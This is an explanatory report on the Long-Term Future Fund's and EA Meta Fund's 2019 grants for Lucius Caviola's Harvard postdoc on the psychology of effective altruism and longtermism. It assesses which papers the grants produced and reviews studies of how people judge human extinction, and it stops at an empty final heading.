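# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 grant to Lucius Caviola for research on the psychology of longtermism

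## What the fund paid for and the reasons it gave

In its April 2019 round, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave the psychologist Lucius Caviola $50,000 towards a two-year research post at Harvard University, where he planned to study the psychology of effective altruism and longtermism. The LTFF is a donor-funded grantmaker that supports work meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects. It is part of Effective Altruism Funds, a donation platform that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran at the time. Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and acting on them. Longtermism (spelled "long-termism" in the 2019 documents) is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do. A related subject in psychology is the moral circle, the set of beings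 whose interests a person thinks count morally, which may or may not include foreigners, animals or people not yet born.

The EA Meta Fund, a sister fund on the same platform, paid a further $80,000 towards the same post. It backs projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement and its research rather than any single cause. When a new team took over the fund, they renamed it from the EA Community Fund to fit the grants they intended to make, as they explained in *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*.

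### The round and the grant

The LTFF took applications for about a month early in 2019, then reopened them for another two weeks after receiving an unexpected donation of about $715,000. According to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), the payout page for the round, the fund gave $875,150 to 21 grantees, so the donation equaled about four fifths of the total. Most of the money went to AI safety research, forecasting projects and groups teaching rationality. Caviola's grant was the only one for a postdoc. At $50,000, it tied for fourth largest, and the median grant was $30,000. His one-line description of the project reads "Conducting postdoctoral research at Harvard on the psychology of EA/long-termism".

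The payout page lists the date as 21 March 2019, but the fund almost certainly did not pay the money that day. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) announced the round on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in a post that was online by 9 April. At that point, all 23 of the managers' recommendations, worth $923,150, were still awaiting CEA's due diligence. Two were later dropped, one because it did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals and the other because a private donor funded it first. That left the 21 grants on the payout page, worth $875,150. The Meta Fund's payout date, 8 March, may also not be the day it paid the money, since its managers, Ding, Foster and colleagues (2019), published their reasons in March but delayed their Forum post until CEA had finished its checks. Neither fund states the day Caviola received any money.

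The grant was for the Harvard laboratory of Joshua Greene, a psychologist who studies moral judgment. It did not pay for Caviola's doctorate at Oxford, which he was finishing at the time, or for his role as a research collaborator of the Global Priorities Institute there.

| | LTFF | EA Meta Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Grant towards the postdoc | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Stated payout date | 21 March 2019 | 8 March 2019 |
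| Share of the known $130,000 | 38% | 62% |
| Whole round | $875,150, 21 grantees | $512,000, 10 grantees |
| Share of the round | 5.7% | 15.6% |

The two grants come to $130,000, or $65,000 a year, not counting a later grant of $27,000. Neither fund published the full budget for the post, so the total cost may have been higher. The Meta Fund gave more, both in dollars and as a share of the money it had available.

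### Three sentences from Matt Wage

At the LTFF, the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote it up, if they had time. For Caviola's grant, that was Matt Wage, whose writeup was three sentences long.

Wage opens by saying that Caviola will spend two years at Harvard working with Greene, but does not say why that counts in the grant's favour. Presumably the reason is that an expert at a well-known laboratory had assessed Caviola and accepted him. That is some evidence of his quality, but weaker than an ordinary job offer. Caviola had to bring his own funding, which the Meta Fund disclosed and Wage did not, and a laboratory risks little by accepting a researcher whom somebody else pays.

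Wage then gives the subject of the research and cites a reference, writing that "an EA academic we trust had a positive impression of him". He does not name this academic or say whether they were a psychologist. The impression was of Caviola himself, and Wage reports no opinion on the research plan. Caviola's entry has only this one reference and cites no past work, while Wage's equally short entry just above, for the AI strategy researcher Shahar Avin, links to a piece of past work and cites recommendations from several trusted people.

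The fund normally relied on references. Oliver Habryka, the manager who answered most of the questions on the Forum, explained there that the managers gave considerable weight to testimonials from people they trusted. He estimated that vetting a stranger properly took at least five extra hours and often ten. The managers, who held other jobs, had about a month to get through nearly 100 applications.

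Wage's last sentence explains the split with the Meta Fund but gives no support to the project itself. Some of Caviola's research, on effective altruism, suited the Meta Fund better, and some, on longtermism, suited the LTFF. The two funds had shared a grantee before, when one person ran both. *July 2018* (Beckstead, 2018) records payments to the careers charity 80,000 Hours of $91,450 from one fund and $75,818 from the other. Nobody claimed that the shares of Caviola's funding matched his research, so that 38% of his time would go to longtermism. Both grants supported one person in one post, so a reader cannot assign a study to the LTFF simply because its topic is the far future.

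### The Meta Fund's fuller case

The Meta Fund gave seven reasons in EA Funds' *March 2019* (2019), beginning with Caviola's record. He had published 11 peer-reviewed articles, two of them in top psychology journals, which is a lot for someone just completing a doctorate. This is the only evidence in either writeup that an outsider could have checked in 2019.

Greene's laboratory at Harvard had accepted Caviola for two years on condition that he bring his own research funding. The money would go directly to him and cover his two-year budget, including research costs and a compulsory contribution to Harvard's own costs. The funding condition matters more for judging the grant than anything else the two funds disclosed, because it bears on what would have happened without the money. With no funding, Caviola would not have had the post. But the condition does not show that these two funds were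 the only possible source, and neither reported whether he had applied elsewhere or what he would have done if they had turned him down.

The managers also argued that very good academic research has a high expected impact, and referred to their earlier grant to the Global Priorities Institute for the reasoning. They conceded that psychology is a less obvious field to support than economics or philosophy, but thought that at its higher levels it had been "potentially highly influential", giving Steven Pinker as the example. One famous psychologist is weak evidence about the prospects of a typical postdoc, and Pinker owes much of his influence to popular books, which the grant was not meant to support.

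The managers made a better version of the argument in the next entry on the same page, for the Forethought Foundation, which supports academic work in economics and philosophy. They wrote that much of their reasoning was the same as for the postdoc. They saw academic literature as a form of advocacy that conveys complicated ideas with less distortion than talks or blog posts. They also thought that papers in top journals last, and that influential academics may cite them years later. They accepted that this approach is slow and expensive, since leading journals would take only a few papers a year, but thought the possible benefits justified it. This entry, though about a different grantee, is the closest either fund came to describing what a good result would look like.

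The managers gave two further reasons. They thought a lack of money should not hold back researchers working on effective altruism who had shown excellence. They also judged that the postdoc, a "time-bounded, specific opportunity", had high value of information, even though they called the grant speculative. Value of information usually means that a trial is worth paying for because its outcome will improve later decisions. The managers may have meant this, or they may have meant only that the research would produce useful information, since the same sentence mentions increasing the information available for tackling the world's biggest problems. On the first reading, somebody had to review the outcome afterwards. The Meta Fund set out no plan for doing so. At the LTFF, Habryka told a commenter that proper follow-ups would take too much of the managers' time, and that he expected to review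 past grants when the same people applied again. A review of the fund's 2018 and 2019 grantees appeared in June 2021.

### What the funds left out

Neither writeup names a study that Caviola intended to run or mentions a risk. They also give no hypothesis, target number of papers or other test by which a donor could later judge whether the grant succeeded.

Habryka wrote up 14 of the recommendations in the same LTFF round in much more detail, often with a quotation from the application and sections on his reasoning and concerns. On a $30,000 grant to Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on AI safety, he wrote that he thought Turner's line of research was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems, and that he would probably not have recommended the grant without other researchers' endorsement. He said he felt least confident about a $10,000 grant. For the largest grant of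 the round, $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, he listed the founding staff who had left and doubted that the organisation could keep up its past impact. Readers can compare these concerns with what happened, but they can't do the same for Caviola's grant because no concerns were stated.

The LTFF said its writeups varied in length because some managers had more time than others, so a short writeup does not show that a decision was careless. The process Habryka described was fairly thorough. Each manager and two advisers scored the applications from −5 to +5, discussed in video calls every application that at least one of them liked, and contacted referees. Almost every grant that resulted had at least two fairly strong supporters. Late in the month the team changed the method so that each manager could also direct part of the budget largely at their own discretion unless a colleague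 objected. The two methods produced nearly the same list. The fund did not publish the scores, so it is unclear whether Caviola's grant had broad support or rested mainly on Wage's.

The Meta Fund's managers deliberately left out the risks. They wrote that they had considered risks and reservations, but "we do not discuss these below", and invited anyone who wanted to know more to fill in a form. The July 2019 post, also by Ding, Foster and colleagues (2019), has nearly the same wording, so the omission was a policy and doesn't suggest any particular concern about Caviola.

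The policy was awkward for a fund with this history. Less than a year earlier, Gaensbauer (2018), in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, had complained that the LTFF and the future Meta Fund had made one grant each while holding more than $1 million and almost $600,000 respectively. He urged donors to stop giving until the management improved. He was criticising slow payment and missing updates under Nick Beckstead, who then managed both funds alone, so the complaint does not apply directly to the teams that funded Caviola. Those teams did much better by Gaensbauer's standard, because they paid out regularly and gave reasons. But a donor who reads only the reasons in favour still cannot tell how close the decision was.

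The two grants are also not independent endorsements, because Wage sat on both teams. Ding and colleagues' write-up of the Meta Fund's March round lists him as one of its five authors. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019), he was already a member of the LTFF and became its chair that summer. Beckstead was the Meta Fund's named adviser and one of the two advisers whom the LTFF asked for scores. None of this is improper, and somebody had to coordinate a shared grant. Four other people on each team also had a say, but neither team recorded their views of Caviola.

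There was almost no outside scrutiny, which could have made up for some of this. The LTFF's announcement drew more than 180 comments, many of them about a $28,000 plan to give Harry Potter fan fiction to mathematics prizewinners. One commenter, in a list of doubtful grants, was "still skeptical" of Caviola's postdoc and another research grant, but did not say why. People who replied discussed the videos and start-ups on the list, but not the postdoc. Another commenter presumed, without investigating case by case, that individual donors and larger grantmakers would otherwise have missed 20 of the 23 recommended projects, including Caviola's. The Meta Fund's post received five comments, none of which mentioned him.

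When asked how much more money the fund could use, Habryka answered that further grants would be at most about 20% less valuable than the weakest ones it was already making. By that estimate, the fund could have spent Caviola's $50,000 on another project nearly as valuable as the weakest ones it was already supporting.

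## Which papers can be credited to the grant

Neither fund named a study that Caviola would run, so what the money produced has to be inferred from his publications. The best place to start is when the researchers collected their data, since a grant can't pay for studies that ended before it began or started after it ran out. The next things to check are the paper's funding statement, where the authors say who paid, and their affiliations, which show only where they worked when the paper went to press. The paper's subject is the weakest evidence. Longtermism fits the LTFF's reasons for paying and effective altruism fits the Meta Fund's, but Caviola was studying both before either fund supported him.

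### The two funded years

Lucius Caviola's University of Oxford profile dates his doctorate to 2015–2019 and his Harvard postdoc to 2019–2023, with a visit to New York University in 2022–2023. Harvard Magazine's *Making Charitable Giving More Competent* still described him as a postdoctoral researcher in Greene's laboratory in May 2023. The postdoc therefore lasted about four years, twice the period the two funds said they were supporting.

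Neither the profile nor Caviola's own website lists a funder for the second half. He may have stretched the $130,000, or Harvard or another donor may have paid for it. The $27,000 that he and Greene received in 2020 does not explain it, because that money went to a donation website. He started in 2019, though the month is unclear, so a two-year budget would have run out by the end of 2021. Anything he began after that needs other evidence to connect it to the grant.

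### Two papers on human extinction

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) seems to fit the grant best, but it cannot be credited to the grant, because Caviola's address on the paper is Oxford and an Oxford ethics committee approved all the studies. The paper reports studies of whether people judge human extinction to be far worse than a catastrophe that humanity narrowly survives, which is exactly the subject the LTFF wanted to support. It came out on 21 October 2019, seven months after the LTFF's stated payout date, so the publication date alone would wrongly suggest that the grant funded it.

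The main results were also public before either fund made its decision. Schubert (2018) presented them in *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk at the effective altruism conference EA Global in London. The percentages he gave for his British sample of more than 1,200 people (23, 44, 47, 50 and 77) are the paper's figures, rounded. He also described an American replication and a survey of people focused on reducing extinction risk, both of which are in the paper. The study was therefore part of Caviola's track record and good evidence in early 2019 of what a donor could expect from him, though neither fund mentioned it. It was not yet published, so it can't have been one of the 11 articles that the Meta Fund counted.

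*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, all run outside the two funded years. According to the dates in the paper, the first ran in July 2022, three more between January and March 2023, and the last in March 2024, after Caviola had left Harvard. The ethics approval could mislead readers, because review boards at Harvard and New York University approved the studies, which makes the paper look like a product of the postdoc. The grant arguably made the later work possible by getting Caviola into Greene's laboratory, but by that reasoning it would get credit for everything he has done since.

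### What the authors say about their funding

Three papers name EA Funds as a funder. The most important for an LTFF donor is *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), a set of nine studies on how people compare populations that differ in size and happiness. Its acknowledgments name two funders, Effective Altruism Funds and the Center on Long-Term Risk (a research group that aims to prevent suffering on a vast scale in the future). Caviola conceived the project, collected the data with David Althaus and wrote the first draft.

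The dates also fit. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021) posted a preprint of their research, which had 4,374 participants, on 1 April 2021, about two years after the payouts. The money is unlikely to have run out by then. Some of the nine studies could date from Caviola's last months at Oxford, so it's less certain that all the work began after the money arrived. It's still reasonable to credit the paper to the grant because of the authors' statement.

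The other two papers are about charity. Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021) reviewed psychological research on why people give ineffectively, in "The psychology of (in)effective altruism". They credit EA Funds for Caviola's part and EA Grants, a separate scheme, for Schubert's. Caviola and Greene (2023) tested a way of getting donors to give more to highly effective charities, in "Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching". That paper came out in January 2023, after the funded years, but the 2021 review cites a preprint from March 2021. Harvard's ethics committee approved the studies, and the funding statement lists "Effective Altruism Fund" as Caviola's supporter.

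The three statements name the platform, which housed several funds, but not the LTFF itself. Because the LTFF and the Meta Fund shared the cost of the post, the natural reading is that both contributed to each paper, whatever its subject. The bundling paper's statement could also refer to the 2020 grant. If all three grants count, the LTFF's share of the known money falls from 38% to about 32%.

A Harvard address without such a statement is not enough to credit a paper to the grant. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) examines why people value animals less than humans, and the published article lists Caviola's address as Harvard. He may well have finished the paper on his Harvard salary, but in an earlier manuscript he and his coauthors credit the University of Oxford and the Janggen-Poehn-Foundation with funding the research. The paper also continues the subject of his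 Oxford thesis. His Harvard address is equally weak evidence for another paper about animals, *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022).

The remaining papers have a suitable year and subject but little else to link them to the grant. Caviola's publication list has two 2022 studies of effective altruism, one on the traits that predict interest in it and one on how many students know of it and sympathise with it. It also has two 2020 articles, "The many obstacles to effective giving" and "Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness". Journals often take months to publish a paper, so he and his co-authors may have gathered the data for the 2020 articles before he reached Harvard. In the table, "fits by date and subject" means only that the grant could have paid for the work.

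| Paper | Subject | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caviola and colleagues on population ethics (2022) | Longtermism | Preprint in April 2021; authors name EA Funds and the Center on Long-Term Risk | Credited by the authors |
| Caviola and colleagues, review of ineffective giving (2021) | Effective altruism | Authors name EA Funds for Caviola's part | Credited by the authors |
| Caviola and Greene on donation bundling (2023) | Effective altruism | Preprint in March 2021; authors name EA Funds for Caviola's part | Credited by the authors |
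| Two studies of interest in effective altruism (2022) | Effective altruism | Year and subject only | Fits by date and subject |
| Two articles on donors' mistakes (2020) | Effective altruism | Year and subject only; data may be older | Fits by date and subject |
| Schubert and colleagues on extinction (2019) | Longtermism | Main results presented in 2018; Oxford ethics approval | Not a result |
| Caviola and colleagues on valuing animals (2022) | Moral circle | Manuscript names other funders | Not a result |
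| Coleman and colleagues on extinction (2026) | Longtermism | Data from July 2022 to March 2024 | Not a result |

Only one paper on the LTFF's own subject credits EA Funds. Neither extinction paper does, though a donor might have expected both to be central to the grant's output.

### The research on giving

The same salary supported a good deal of work on charity, which produced the practical results. In their 2021 review, Caviola and colleagues sort the obstacles to effective giving into problems of motivation and mistakes of fact. The first group includes treating the choice of charity as a matter of personal taste, responding to causes that touch us, and gaining little social credit for being effective. The second includes thinking that overhead is waste and not realising how widely charities differ, with the best global health programmes sometimes hundreds or even thousands of times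 more effective than others. The researchers suggest better information, better-designed choices and, in the long run, a change in social norms.

Donation bundling is one of those better-designed choices. It lets people split a gift between their favourite charity and a highly effective one, rather than give up the first to support the second. In Caviola and Greene's first experiment, 895 Americans named their favourite charity and then read about a deworming programme that experts rate as roughly 100 times more effective than a typical charity. Some could give only to one or the other, while the rest could also split the gift equally. Participants then decided how much of $100 to donate, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen participant's decision and let that person keep the remainder.

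*Nudging donors toward more effective giving* (Harvard Gazette, 2023) reported that most people who could split the gift did so, and the total going to the effective charity rose by 76%. In a later experiment, the researchers offered to top up donations by 5% for a gift to the favourite charity alone, 25% for an equal split and 50% for a gift to the effective charity alone. These top-ups raised donations to the effective charity by a further 55%.

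Caviola and Greene turned the method into Giving Multiplier, a public donation website. A donor picks any registered American charity and one from a list of recommended charities, then moves a slider to divide the gift. The match rises with the share given to the recommended charity. Donors can also put that share toward other people's matches, and about a third did so during the first trial. Their contributions covered the matches paid out, which is why Caviola told the Harvard Gazette, "We don't need external funding to keep it going."

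The site did have external funding, however. In EA Funds' *EA Infrastructure Fund* (2020), the renamed Meta Fund reported granting Greene and Caviola $27,000, with $15,000 for matching and the rest for designing and advertising the site. The EA Forum's *Giving Multiplier* page also lists Founders Pledge and Meta-Charity Funders as supporters. The 2020 grant is easier to judge than the postdoc because the managers wrote that they expected a working platform, a large field study and an academic paper. The platform and the paper exist, and the paper includes a real-world trial of the site. But Caviola and Greene say the trial was not a controlled experiment, since they could not both advertise the site publicly and hide its main features from a comparison group.

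The site had raised $3.4 million by late 2024, according to Greene's interview with the podcast Social Science Bites, and Caviola now puts the total at over $6 million. The postdoc grants can't be credited with all of that money. The figure is for donations to "charities" in general, and donors can give as little as a tenth of each gift to a recommended one. Some donors would have supported the recommended charities anyway, though perhaps not many, since only 27% of donors in the trial had heard of their chosen effective charity before they visited the site. Other funders and several years of work after 2021 also contributed to the total.

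### The one outside review

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, published in June 2021, is the closest thing there is to an independent evaluation of the LTFF's early grants. It covers the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so the grantees had about two years or more to produce something. For each one, Sempere briefly searched Google, the EA Forum and the related discussion site LessWrong, then judged how the project had gone. He mostly did not contact the grantees. He described his approach as aiming for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time.

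| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He could judge 17 of the 23 grants, and by his count 11 of those did at least as well as expected. He excluded another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. He published only two of his verdicts on individuals, on Robert Miles, who makes videos on AI alignment, and Vyacheslav Matyuhin, who ran a community centre in Moscow. He shared the others with some of the fund's managers but worried that publishing them would hurt people who had taken reasonable risks, and that some of his quick judgments might be wrong.

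Caviola's grant could therefore be in any row of the table or among the five that Sempere left out. A search in June 2021 would have turned up the review of ineffective giving and preprints of the other two credited papers, so the "very little information" category seems unlikely. Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done similar work tended to do significantly better, and Caviola clearly had. But this is a guess, because nobody has published the verdict. Sempere also measured success against expectations, and the LTFF had not stated any for this grant.

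### What would have happened without the money

Caviola needed outside funding to take up the Harvard post, but it's hard to say what the LTFF's $50,000 changed. If the LTFF had declined, the Meta Fund might have paid more, or another donor might have provided the money. Caviola also had somewhere else to work, since he was already collaborating with the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. He had helped run the first extinction study there without a Harvard post.

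The credited papers probably differ in how much they depended on Caviola's move to Harvard. Greene is neither an author of the population ethics paper nor thanked in its acknowledgments. Caviola could plausibly have done that research at Oxford, given a salary, although perhaps more slowly. By contrast, Greene helped design the bundling experiments, co-wrote the paper on them and founded Giving Multiplier with Caviola. That project is hard to imagine in the same form without the move. This is slightly awkward for the LTFF, because the work that depended most on the Harvard post was about charitable giving, which was the Meta Fund's part of the arrangement.

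After Harvard, Caviola returned to Oxford as a senior research fellow at the Global Priorities Institute from 2023 to 2025. He is now an assistant professor in the social science of AI at Cambridge, where he directs Cambridge Digital Minds. The group extends his earlier work on the moral circle from animals to AI systems that may have minds. Its researchers study how experts and the public think about that possibility, and how governments and companies should prepare for it.

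All 16 entries under artificial intelligence on Caviola's current publication list date from 2024 or later. He co-wrote five of them with Jeff Sebo, the philosopher he visited at New York University in 2022–2023, after the two funded years. By the tests used here, none of this work is a result of the grant. A funder who sees a postdoc as an investment in a person might still count some of it, but would have to explain why Caviola, who had 11 publications before finishing his doctorate, would not have had a research career without the grant.

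## What the studies found about human extinction

Caviola's two papers on human extinction are his most direct work on the LTFF's subject, although the grant did not produce them. The first tests a prediction by the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

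Schubert and colleagues changed the outcomes to no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. They lowered the middle figure from 99% to make recovery more plausible. In a world of 8 billion people, the 80% catastrophe kills 6.4 billion, and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. Judged by deaths alone, going from no catastrophe to 80% is four times as bad as going from 80% to extinction. But only extinction also prevents all future lives, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom the researchers cite, conservatively estimates at 10 million billion, or more than a million for each person alive today.

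Parfit pointed out that people could agree with him for different reasons. Some care about total happiness, most of which may lie in the future. Others care more about science, art and moral progress, and expect the greatest achievements to come in later centuries. In the studies, anyone who thinks the second step is the greater loss counts as finding extinction uniquely bad.

### The 2019 experiments

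Schubert and colleagues first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. The main experiments included 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. A last group was made up of 71 people recruited through effective altruism channels who named reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) as their most important cause.

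Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Most put no catastrophe first and extinction last. Those participants then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers randomly gave some participants other versions of the outcomes. In one version, the catastrophes killed zebras instead of people. In another, they left people unable to have children but did not kill them. The researchers expected both changes to weaken participants' focus on the victims.

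Two more versions concerned the future. One kept the original outcomes but reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, explaining that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe but would have no future after the 100% one. In the other, unless everyone died, humanity would go on to live for a very long time in a utopia without war, crime or depression.

| Version | British adults | Americans | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
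|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages show how many found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking. Parfit was right about most people in the three ordinary samples. The reminder and the utopia had large effects in both countries. The effect of sterilisation is less certain, because it raised the share by 23 percentage points in Britain but only 10 in the US, where the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The zebra result appeared in both countries, but another possible explanation is that people are used to thinking about wild animals as species to conserve and about humans as individuals.

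The paper misreports two statistics for the British sample, though correcting them strengthens the results. The researchers compared the utopia and control versions using a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if the version made no difference. They report a value of 30.30, which belongs to the comparison between the reminder and the control. In the utopia version, 165 of 215 people found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 50 of 213 in the control, which gives a value of about 120. The reported value for zebras, 8.82, matches the American result, while the British counts give about 20.

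The pattern is much the same when participants who gave an unexpected ranking are included. Among all British participants, 19% found extinction uniquely bad in the control and 67% did in the utopia version. Among all the Oxford students, the shares were 24% and 65%. Excluding people who gave an unexpected ranking could have distorted the comparison because their share varied between versions. Among the students, it was 34% in the control and 15% in the utopia version.

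### Neglect of the future or a moral view?

Schubert and colleagues argue that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. They caution that the control answers may not be people's well-considered views. The British results partly fit their explanation. If the added texts only moved people towards finding extinction uniquely bad, about a quarter of the British sample held that view without prompting, a quarter needed only the reminder, a quarter needed the promise of a utopia, and a quarter rejected it even then. The American shares, in the same order, were 19%, 21%, 27% and 33%.

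Neglect is a good explanation for the people whom the reminder swayed, but a weaker one for the half of the British sample and 61% of the American sample who still thought the first step was worse, having just read that extinction would leave humanity no future. They may have skimmed the text, or they may have held a moral view on which that answer is correct.

The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls this an "equivalence view", on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in bringing it about. On such a view, killing 6.4 billion people is worse than killing the remaining 1.6 billion, even after careful thought about the future. Torres, who holds a version of this view, still wants to prevent extinction by catastrophe, because no other catastrophe could kill as many people. Parfit (2017)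 discussed principles that support such views, such as the principle that an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one. He called them "deeply mistaken", but his objection was moral, and he did not accuse anyone of forgetting the future.

The 2019 experiments can't separate these possibilities because the main task did not ask for reasons. In a later study by Coleman and colleagues, Americans who were given a list of reasons why extinction would be bad most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. The first two reasons go beyond the immediate victims. Many people evidently do care about the future when somebody mentions it, which supports the neglect explanation, although endorsing a reason from a list doesn't show how much weight people give it compared with billions of deaths.

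Schubert and colleagues also found that people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. They suggest that careful thought may lead to that conclusion, but the evidence for this is weak because good scorers may differ from other people in many ways. The effect also looks small. The paper gives odds ratios of 1.6 for Britain and 1.2 for the US, but the British figure is probably a misprint for 1.16, the value implied by the coefficient beside it.

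The utopia version arguably leads respondents. They read that the future will be wonderful, that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, and that humanity will recover from the 80% catastrophe. People in the control might have doubted that humanity would recover, and so counted part of the lost future in the first step. The researchers attribute the jump from 50% to 77% to the quality of the future, but any of these changes could have contributed. No version described a bleak future or reminded people to think of the victims, so it's unclear how easily the answers would have moved the other way.

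The objection matters most if one reads 77% as public opinion. People in the preliminary study expected the future to be only about as good as the present, so the utopia describes a world most of them did not expect. The experiment is more convincing as a test of whether the quality of the future matters. The preliminary study supports this without any leading text, since the better participants expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be (a correlation of 0.51).

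In a blog post about the paper he wrote with colleagues, Schubert said that people's views on how bad extinction would be "may be relatively unstable", partly because most people have not thought much about the question.

### How likely extinction would have to be

Coleman and colleagues asked why society does not give preventing extinction a higher priority. Their five studies, four in the US and one in China, had 2,147 participants. About two thirds of those they asked said extinction within 100 years would be bad, and fewer than 10% said it would be good. In the first American study, 92% thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk. Participants in that study gave a median guess that the world spends 2% of its income on this, and the median amount they wanted it to spend was 11%.

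Participants' median estimate of the chance of human extinction in roughly the next century was 5% in two American samples and 15% in the Chinese sample. The researchers cite a separate survey of 80 experts on extinction risk, whose median estimate was 6%.

The researchers then asked how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to be society's highest priority, a figure they call the required likelihood. The median was 30% in the US and 40% in China. Most participants (71% and 64%) gave a required likelihood above their own estimate of the risk, which implies that they don't consider extinction likely enough to be the top priority.

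Another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth. Healthcare came first, followed by poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transport and car crashes ranked lower than extinction. People disagreed more about extinction than about any other issue. Its ranks had a standard deviation of 2.73, above the 2.3 that would result if people had spread their answers evenly from first to last, so many must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

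The answers about priorities are also inconsistent. In the first American study, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society, yet 71% gave a required likelihood above their own estimate. At least a third must therefore have agreed that extinction risk should be the top priority while also indicating, in effect, that extinction is too unlikely for that. Neither answer is a very good guide to what people would give up to reduce the risk, because it is easy to agree with a statement about a single issue and people aren't used to putting a number on a required likelihood.

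Coleman and colleagues compare people's answers with expected value reasoning, in which a person multiplies the probability of each outcome of an action by its value, adds up the results and chooses the action with the highest total. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives saves 100 lives on average, so it is better than saving one life for certain. Similarly, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths among people alive today, not counting future lives. The researchers use expected value reasoning as a standard of rational choice and do not claim that ordinary people follow it.

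However, the standard applies to actions, while a required likelihood concerns the size of a problem. If a programme reduced the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.9999%, it would save 8,000 of today's people on average. If the same money could save 10,000 through better healthcare, somebody who counted only living people would be right to choose healthcare, even though a 5% risk means 400 million expected deaths. Giving weight to future lives could reverse the answer. A high required likelihood is therefore not irrational in itself, because it may reflect doubts about how much anyone can do. Coleman and colleagues accept that they did not examine such doubts in detail or rigorously study how much people favour those already alive.

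### Two attempts to change people's priorities

The researchers next tried to change people's minds. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be to make preventing it the very highest priority. All participants then answered the same question about human extinction. Thinking about the city first was meant to make people notice how much more was at stake in extinction. The world has about 8,000 times as many people, so someone who required a 40% chance for the city should, counting deaths alone, accept 0.005% for the world.

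The median required likelihood for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. But when participants weighed preventing extinction against five other issues, such as healthcare and education, their answers barely changed. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it. Coleman and colleagues take this as some evidence that people do not set priorities by comparing the likelihood of extinction with the required likelihood.

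That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment was a weak test of it. The city question cut the share of people whose required likelihood exceeded their own estimate from 75% to 63%, a shift of only about 12% of the sample. Even if all of those people had then moved a full point towards preventing extinction, the average would have risen by just 0.12. The actual rise was 0.10, which is too small to distinguish from chance with about 500 people in each group. The city question may also have changed the number people wrote down without changing what they believed, because after giving a figure for a city, they would look inconsistent if they did not give a lower one for the world.

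In the other experiment, half of the 568 American participants took a 10- to 15-minute course on expected value reasoning. They practised on problems such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands of people, and 85% got at least two of the three problems right. The researchers then told them to apply the method to extinction. The course had no significant effect on the required likelihood (a median of 20%, against 22% without it) or on priorities (−0.69 against −0.68).

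The course lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, which the researchers had not predicted. As a result, more people than before thought extinction was too unlikely to be the top priority. The course may have made people more careful with probabilities. It could also have pushed priorities in opposite directions, by drawing attention to the stakes while making extinction seem less likely. The researchers suggest that people may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, may already have been reasoning in roughly this way, or may have fairly fixed priorities.

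The abstract of the accepted manuscript, *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, favours the last explanation and describes these judgments as "relatively fixed". Comparing the two experiments makes that doubtful. Without any intervention, the average priority score was 0.54 in the first and −0.68 in the second, a gap about 12 times the difference that the city question made. Both samples were Americans recruited through the site Prolific within about two months. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so the reason for the gap is unknown. One possible reason is that participants in the first study had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened.

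### How far to trust the numbers

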